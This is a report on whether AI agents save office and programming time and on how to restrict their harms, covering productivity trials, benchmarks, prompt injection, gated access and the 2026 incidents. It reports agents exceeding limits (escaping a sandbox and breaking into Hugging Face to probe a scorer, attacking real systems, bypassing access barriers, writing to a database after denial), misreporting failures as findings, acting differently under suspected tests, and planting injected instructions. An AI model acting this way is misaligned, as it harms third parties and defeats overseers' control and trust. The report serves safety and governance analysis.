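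The agent's report can't replace this check, because agents usually report flawed work as done. Checking also limits the time saved, even when the agent is reliable. Suppose the expense claim from the first section takes 15 minutes by hand, and that instructing the agent and comparing the amounts with the receipts takes six. An agent that succeeds 96% of the time saves 8.4 minutes on average, and a perfect agent would save only nine minutes.

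### Field experiments with programmers

The most careful field evidence comes from programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the paper's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

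Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. That 39-point gap is a good reason to distrust surveys, including METR's own. According to VibecodedThis, technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

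Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One said he or she avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

These effects probably make the measured saving too small. If the withheld tasks made up a fifth of the developers' work and AI would have halved the time spent on them, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 13%. The first trial may have had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

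Time per task is also becoming harder to define. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long each task took. Some said the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

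*AI coding tools and productivity* (2026) concludes that the results of other studies conflict. It covers trials by Anthropic and by MIT economists, a study at SAP that used wearable devices, and a comparison of projects before and after they adopted Cursor.

The most impressive figures come from single cases. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* repeats an example from Anthropic's launch announcement, in which Fable 5 carried out a migration across Stripe's 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day. Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months. CodingFleet calculates a 60-fold speedup by dividing 1,200 hours of human work by 20 hours of machine time, but this omits the time Stripe's engineers spent preparing and reviewing the migration. Even so, that work would have had to take most of the two months to cancel the saving. The example is good evidence that agents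 can save a lot of time on large, repetitive code changes, but not that they do so in a programmer's ordinary work.

None of this evidence transfers easily to office work. Programmers can often run automated tests on an agent's output and undo a bad change, but an employee whose agent has submitted the wrong expense claim can do neither.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

METR's trials compared people working with and without AI. The main tests outside programming instead give an agent the whole job and check whether the result is good enough, so they measure replacement but not the value of partial help.

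The largest of these is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

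The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the mid-2026 tests. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, which it could operate through the screen or the command line. The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 15.8%. Anthropic now lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

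That increase may have made the agents worth paying for. The average project paid $600, and the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each attempt. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at the lower success rate and about $360 at 41.3%, not counting the time people spend briefing the agent and checking the result.

Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose, whereas agents in OSWorld 2.0 did much worse on longer tasks. If *p* stays the same as *T* grows, the time-saved formula gives a larger saving. For a ten-hour project with one hour of briefing and checking, a 41.3% success rate would save about three hours on average.

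The client still has to recognise the failures, and this can take professional skill. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and a good-looking picture made with an image generator. The client would have had to open the model to discover that it was crude. The Center also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older agents, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A company can use a second agent to improve the first one's work, as the Center did with a critic that sent work back for revision, but it can't yet rely on an agent for the final check.

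Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results against the standards it applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

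One of Astra's mistakes shows why checking can be slow. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the finished report would have had to examine the experiment's set-up to see that the finding was false.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general capabilities index. Two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. The models tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which is another reason not to let them grade themselves.

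"None" is slightly harsh, because Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the test after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If a tester keeps removing the tasks that agents have mastered, the agents will always appear to fail at everything.

Models vary widely in how well they complete a whole day's work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules over a simulated nine-hour day. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A claim about what "AI agents" can take over therefore means little unless it names the model.

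### Old software without a new interface

The office tests by Artificial Analysis showed that agents can operate some programs through the screen alone. But those tests used Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which are much more familiar than a 20-year-old stock-control system.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that high scores on other tests overstate agents' skill with graphical interfaces because the agents often avoid them. To book a hotel in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found its internal programming interface and sent the reservation directly to it. Steelman Labs is a start-up developing a rival kind of agent, so it has an interest in finding this flaw, but its examples are specific. Agents may have no such alternative when they use an old program on a remote desktop.

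Using the screen costs more than using code when both can do the same job. An attempt at one of the office tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 through the browser and $0.94 with code. On a set of longer banking tasks, code cost about 80% less than the browser for GPT-6.1 Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. If an interface cost $20,000 to build and saved $1.96 per run, it would pay for itself after about 10,200 runs. That would take about two months for a company that performs the task 5,000 times a month, so it should build the interface. At 50 times a month it would take 17 years, so the company should use the screen. The claim about old software is strongest for the many small jobs that never justified paying a programmer.

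### How large are the gains?

People who expect large gains can point first to how quickly agents are improving. The share of freelance projects that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so any field trial that takes months to run and publish describes agents that are obsolete by the time it appears. The time saved can also rise faster than the success rate, because an agent that only breaks even saves nothing, and each further success saves the full time of a task. Finally, METR's developers gave up paid work to avoid working without AI, which is better evidence than a survey answer because it cost them money.

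Sceptics can reply that people may prefer a tool because it makes work less tiring, whether or not it makes them faster. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppliers also choose which successes to publish, and those stories have no comparison group. The sceptics' best argument is that agents make mistakes that look like finished work, the people and models that review the work miss some of them, and every missed mistake makes the recorded saving larger.

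In July, Steelman Labs wrote that "it's easier to just do the work yourself". This was about right for long office workflows, as the formula gives no saving at the 20.6% success rate that Steelman Labs cited. It is no longer a safe generalisation, because the best agents now complete about twice as many of those workflows. In programming, a saving is now more likely than a loss, but METR's data don't show whether any saving is small or large. For long office jobs, whether there is a saving or a loss still depends on how well the employer checks the work, which no supplier can promise.

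### Running a trial in one organisation

An employer can measure how agents affect its own work better than any published study can. It should list the tasks first and then choose at random which ones employees may give to an agent, so that nobody can leave out the tasks they would hate to do by hand. METR relied on volunteers, but an employer can require staff to complete both the tasks that allow an agent and those that don't. If staff would still avoid some tasks, METR suggests giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or randomising by person so that each participant uses AI for all tasks or none.

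Employees should record the minutes they spend instructing the agent, checking its work and redoing it, and the employer should count abandoned tasks as well as finished ones. Reviewers should grade the quality of the work without knowing whether a person or an agent did it. They should also fully recheck a random sample of the agent's work that employees have accepted, because this is the only way to estimate how many failures employees miss.

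The trial also has to be large. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide, even though the whole study covered more than 800 tasks. A company that tries an agent with a dozen employees for a month can detect whether it halves the time per task, but probably not whether it saves 10%.

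## Identifying the harms that a restriction should prevent

A trial of this kind measures how much time an agent saves, but not what the agent might damage. Anyone designing a restriction has to identify the harm it should prevent first, because a control that works against one kind of harm can be useless against another. In the expense example, a dishonest employee could have the agent claim for trips that never happened. A stranger could send an email with hidden text that redirects the agent. The agent could overwrite the wrong file while saving the receipts. Thousands of agents could file claims on the same evening and overload the expenses site. If the employer requires employees to approve each claim before the agent submits it, an honest employee may catch the agent's mistakes, but the rule won't stop a dishonest employee from approving a false claim.

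These harms overlap, since damage to a website can begin with a malicious user, a stranger or a faulty agent. Such damage still needs separate treatment, because the site's owner didn't choose the agent and doesn't control its settings.

### A user who means harm

Fraud and intrusion involve much repetitive work, such as opening accounts, filling in forms, writing to strangers and trying again after a failure. An agent can do this work for a criminal as easily as for anyone else. It can also supply skills the criminal lacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

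In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group split the work into small, innocent-looking requests and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

A supplier can train its model to refuse such work, but the model may not refuse all of it. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* lists refusal rates for malicious computer tasks in isolated test environments with no other safeguards running. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of the tasks, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%. Anthropic describes the rate for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to those of other recent Claude models.

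These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because a model can refuse only the requests it identifies as malicious. A false expense claim, for example, looks the same to an agent as a true one. This is the main argument for vetting users as well as training models.

### An outsider who misleads the agent

A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same form, as text and images, and nothing in that form reliably marks which it should follow. Anyone who can write a product review, an email or a comment in a shared document can therefore try to give the agent instructions. If this attack, called prompt injection, succeeds, the attacker gains whatever access the user has given the agent.

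In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded an attempt by an AI agent to plant hidden instructions on the live internet. AISI was testing the agent for hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to plant the instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

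Agents that work through a screen have been much easier to mislead than agents that write code. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system that used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 15 attempts would have succeeded about 95% of the time, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In the rest, repeated attempts worked, and each attempt takes an attacker very little effort.

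Newer models resist injection attacks far better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios when it ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works, the success rate was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools, and reports success rates of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have used the same attacks, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

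Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios, and an attacker can invent dissimilar ones. An attacker can also target many agents at once. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. If 10,000 agents read a public page containing such an attack and the same rate held, the attacker would take over about 21 of them. A restriction should therefore limit what a misled agent can reach, and not rely only on the model's resistance.

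### An agent that errs or exceeds its task

An agent can also do damage when the user is honest, the instruction is clear and no one else interferes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured this in *OSGuard* with 45 tasks adapted from OSWorld. They kept each instruction and changed the computer's setup so that a convenient way to finish the task would cause damage but a safe way still existed. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The browser also holds history from other sites, which the agent will delete if it clears everything.

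Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete all the original tasks. It also completed all 45 changed versions, but did some damage in 17 of them, an unsafe completion rate of 37.8%. An ordinary benchmark would have counted all 45 as successes. The agent did worst where it could overwrite or delete something. The exact rate is a poor guide to current agents because Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model and the small number of tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 52%.

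The researchers then added a guardrail, a second model that examines each action before the harness carries it out. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and the guardrail also stopped one run that had previously succeeded. The guardrail model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of isolated actions correctly, but only half of those from the changed tasks. Clicking "clear history", for example, looks like progress unless the reviewer takes into account what else is in the list.

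Other safety tests measure different failures, so their results can't be combined into a single "unsafe rate". *OS-Harm* (2025) covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself, while *RiOSWorld* (2025) adds hazards such as phishing pages and pop-ups. *AutoElicit* (2026) makes small changes to harmless instructions until an agent does something harmful. *BLIND-ACT* (2025) uses ambiguous, contradictory or impossible goals. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) lists *VeriOS-Bench*, which covers untrustworthy situations. Some test items are doubtful, because *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that certain phishing scenarios use copies of real sites that differ only in their web address, and that agents often start the test already on the page.

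The best recent figures come from OpenAI's workplace test, which puts agents in email, messaging, sales and project-management programs, with vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
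|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Written instructions alone prevented four in five of Sol's unauthorised transactions but had no effect on Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent won't stop to ask about a disclosure it doesn't detect. In a related comparison of rival models, OpenAI found misaligned outcomes in 2.4% of cases for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed that test and selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

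### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious known cases of agents exceeding their tasks happened while suppliers and evaluators were testing the agents' hacking ability. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target.

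OpenAI had given the agents isolated computers without direct access to the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store, using a shared login. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

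Many of the tasks may have had no solution. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used Hugging Face logins they had found exposed online and flaws in the platform to run their own code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories.

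METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR says they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

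A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent's aim matters for understanding the model, but a company whose private code has been copied has much the same clean-up to do whatever that aim was. OpenAI's on-call staff also missed an early chance to intervene. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

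Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth later. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The hacking safeguards were off here too, and the instructions didn't say which systems the models could attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public store for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing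 to abort its task.

Anthropic at first treated these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

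AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in a hacking test and had the suppliers' safeguards disabled. On 28 July, it noticed unusual traffic leaving the test. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing safeguards, whereas AISI had not expected behaviour of this severity. The AI Incident Database lists a similar case at Meta in August.

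The three main cases point to different weaknesses in how the AI systems were isolated. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's barrier had a hole that nobody had noticed, and AISI had deliberately left the internet open. All three would have formally met a rule that only required suppliers to test in a sandbox.

### Testing whether newer models stay in scope

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model would attack something outside its task when the task was too hard. In ExploitGym, an agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The system card reports 55.4% for Sol at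 maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always failed without going after the second flag.

OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test, which makes the improvement more convincing. But the test covers only two planted services, and AISI got a less favourable result in a related situation. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where the internet appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

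Clear limits in the instructions are therefore easy to add and effective, though not sufficient. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages, so the harness, not the model, should check whether a person has approved an action.

### Harm to the services an agent visits

Agents can harm a website by sending too many requests, creating false accounts, or taking up the time of the people who run it. These harms can occur even if the agent completes its user's task perfectly. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, sustained traffic from OpenAI's agents made OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory unavailable. In the AISI case, GitHub, which hosts software projects, confirmed that some of the agent's actions violated its terms of service. Regardless of who turns out to be legally responsible, GitHub staff had to help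 remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

OpenAI's workplace test found service disruption in 0.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. With the confirmation policy, the rates were 1.0% and 0.3%. Such a test can detect an agent that breaks a service, but not the combined load from many well-behaved agents. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 480 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 workflow. If a tenth of those calls loaded a page on the same site, 1,000 users running one such task each would generate 48,000 page loads, even though no individual user had done anything unreasonable.

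A site can't count on a warning to stop an agent. OpenAI tested how models react to low-stakes barriers, such as an "access denied" message, during office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran this test without its other safeguards, but a site can't tell which safeguards a visiting agent has.

### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

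The break-ins happened under conditions that few offices would reproduce. The agents had instructions to hack something, their safeguards were off, some tasks had no legitimate solution, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running a model with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied to Sol, which went out of scope in 48% of runs on these very hard tasks, about one run in 200 would still do so.

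Milder versions of the same conditions occur in ordinary work, where agents run into missing menu options, expired logins and impossible requests. The closest evidence on how they respond comes from programming. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had Sol and Astra each continue from the same point, and used another AI model to simulate the replies from other software. A monitor flagged misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 73 of Sol's tasks (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). In one case, the user had asked Astra to add test accounts to a workspace. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it wrote the accounts directly into the database.

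Astra had a serious case in about one task in 1,600. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would have about six such cases daily. OpenAI cautions that its engineers' work differs from its customers'. The rate in offices may be lower, because most employees give agents less powerful access than engineers do, or higher, because they are worse at noticing what an agent has done.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated programming tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found such remarks in about half of its samples at maximum effort and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those samples were weak evidence. Suspecting a test can also make a model's results look worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5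 incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions 80% of the time and two newer Claude models did so roughly 30% of the time, but the newer models acted only after stating that nothing around them was real.

The hacking tests are therefore good evidence of what a control must withstand when an office agent misbehaves, but they don't reliably estimate how often that will happen. The hundredfold reduction came from the harness and instructions, not from a change to the model, so a deployer who writes their own harness or runs an open-weight model doesn't automatically get it. A regulator that accepts a low rate of misbehavior measured in a supplier's product as grounds for lighter rules should apply those rules only where the same safeguards are running.

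### Matching controls to harms

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws two old lessons from the Hugging Face case, which are to isolate whatever runs code and to monitor the logins that turn a small breach into a large one. Both measures work against a mistaken or misled agent because they limit damage even when nobody can predict what the agent will do. They are much weaker against a user who owns the machine and the accounts.

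| Harm | Controls that can reach it | Controls that cannot, or barely |
|---|---|---|
| A user who means harm | Vetting and gated access; trained refusals; the supplier's monitoring; fraud checks by websites; criminal law | Confirmation steps, because the user will approve; a sandbox or permissions that the user controls; any supplier control once the weights are open |
| An outsider who misleads the agent | Training against prompt injection; limits on which pages and messages the agent reads; least privilege; confirmation before data leaves or money moves | Vetting users, because the user is innocent; trained refusal of malicious users; penalties for an attacker whom nobody can identify |
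| An agent that errs or exceeds its task | Least privilege; a sandbox with no open route out; explicit limits in the instructions; confirmation enforced by the harness; backups | Vetting users; filters for malicious text, because there is none; lists of approved sites, if the mistake happens on an approved site |
| Harm to the services it visits | Limits on request rates, set by the site or the supplier; reliable identification of agents; account checks; rules on who pays for damage | A sandbox, if the task requires the site; confirmation by the user, who doesn't bear the cost; warnings that the agent can ignore; a self-reported user-agent string |

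## Deciding who may use the capability

Confirmation steps can't stop a dishonest user, but the supplier can decide beforehand who gets the agent and who gets its most dangerous skills. It can keep a model internal, release it to selected partners, offer it to anyone who passes a check, or sell it to everybody under usage rules. The large suppliers now combine these approaches. Their strictest limits apply to hacking and biology, not to computer use itself, so a customer who wants an agent to file expense claims needs little more than a paid account.

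### From staged release to structured access

In 2019, OpenAI published its text model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November, while looking for signs of misuse. A staged release delays access but eventually makes the weights public. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let approved developers send requests to the model over the internet.

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this second approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer lets people use the system without giving them a copy, which can block dangerous uses while preserving safe ones. Shevlane's condition is that users must not be able to get around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Structured access also lets the developer tighten or loosen the rules after release, which is impossible for copies people have already downloaded.

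### Internal models and selected partners

A supplier that keeps a model internal needs staff logins, isolated machines and protection against theft of the weights. This prevents customers from misusing the model, but the model can still do harm by itself, as OpenAI found when an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping a model internal also doesn't stop a rival from building something similar, and it prevents outsiders from using the model to find flaws in their own software.

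Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations received the model in April 2026 to search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Because the supplier picks every partner, a stranger can't get access by lying on an application. But a partner's dishonest employee can misuse the model, a thief can steal a partner's login, and the supplier is likely to pick organisations it already knows.

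The partner stage can also be too short for anyone to prepare. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days is long enough to notice a faulty service, but not to find and patch many flaws. OpenAI instead relied mainly on refusals. At launch, Astra would review and patch code but would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates an attack.

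### Gated access for security work

Refusing everyone hinders defenders, who often have to write the attack to find out whether a flaw is real. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a separate route to access for them. By April, OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

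Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, had a single level of access until 6 October 2026. It now has three, and the Glasswing partners are moving to the highest, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval adds | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration; multi-factor login |
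| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of security work; background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults applying for themselves | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
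| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber | Review of the organisation; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Approved users often get the same model as everyone else, with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos, the version for approved users, and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable adds safeguards that block or limit risky work, but these have little effect on ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

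The checks establish who the applicant is and whether the work is plausible. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, work order or client reference.

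Much of the remaining requirements' purpose is to protect the account from thieves, because someone with a stolen login could bypass the identity check. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical key whose credential can't be copied to another device. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently accepts only access keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no access keys. If an organisation on one of Anthropic's higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

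Customers still face restrictions after they are approved. Anthropic retains data from enrolled users to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Neither company lets approved customers simply resell the access. OpenAI leaves the looser settings off until someone enables them for a particular user or project, so a customer can limit them to its security team.

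Suppliers can withdraw access quickly, and the user has little recourse. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, an individual who turns off the required account security can lose approval and then has to repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of regaining approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to apply again under the current rules and could still be refused.

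These programmes remain weak against a qualified person with bad intentions. A passport confirms who someone is and a certificate in offensive security confirms that they know how to attack a computer, but neither shows what they intend to do. The supplier has to detect the crime from the requests themselves, and a real intrusion can look much like an authorised test until the supplier learns that the client's permission was false.

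### Selling to everyone under usage rules

A supplier that sells to the public knows its customers mainly through their accounts and payment records. It enforces its rules by training the model to refuse prohibited requests, by using classifiers (programs that scan requests for prohibited content), and by closing accounts. For Astra, OpenAI also monitors the agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. A suspicious task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may pause until the user reviews the next action, while one run through the API stops.

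Controlling who may use the capability deters casual misuse and leaves records that investigators can use. It fails when each request looks innocent, as happened when a group misused Claude Code in 2025. A banned customer can also return under another name. Forkast reports that Anthropic has publicly complained of roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The complaint is part of a dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model.

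Classifiers also block honest users. A writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was studying malware that targeted Claude Code and asked Claude which files the malware searched and where it sent stolen credentials. Claude blocked the request and pointed the writer to the form for verified access. A defender in that position needs an answer within hours. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

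### Limits by region and nationality

Suppliers can also exclude places or groups of people. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and says it can't approve users where its identity and eligibility requirements don't allow it. A supplier can estimate a user's location from their network address, but can't determine their nationality from it, and users can disguise the address.

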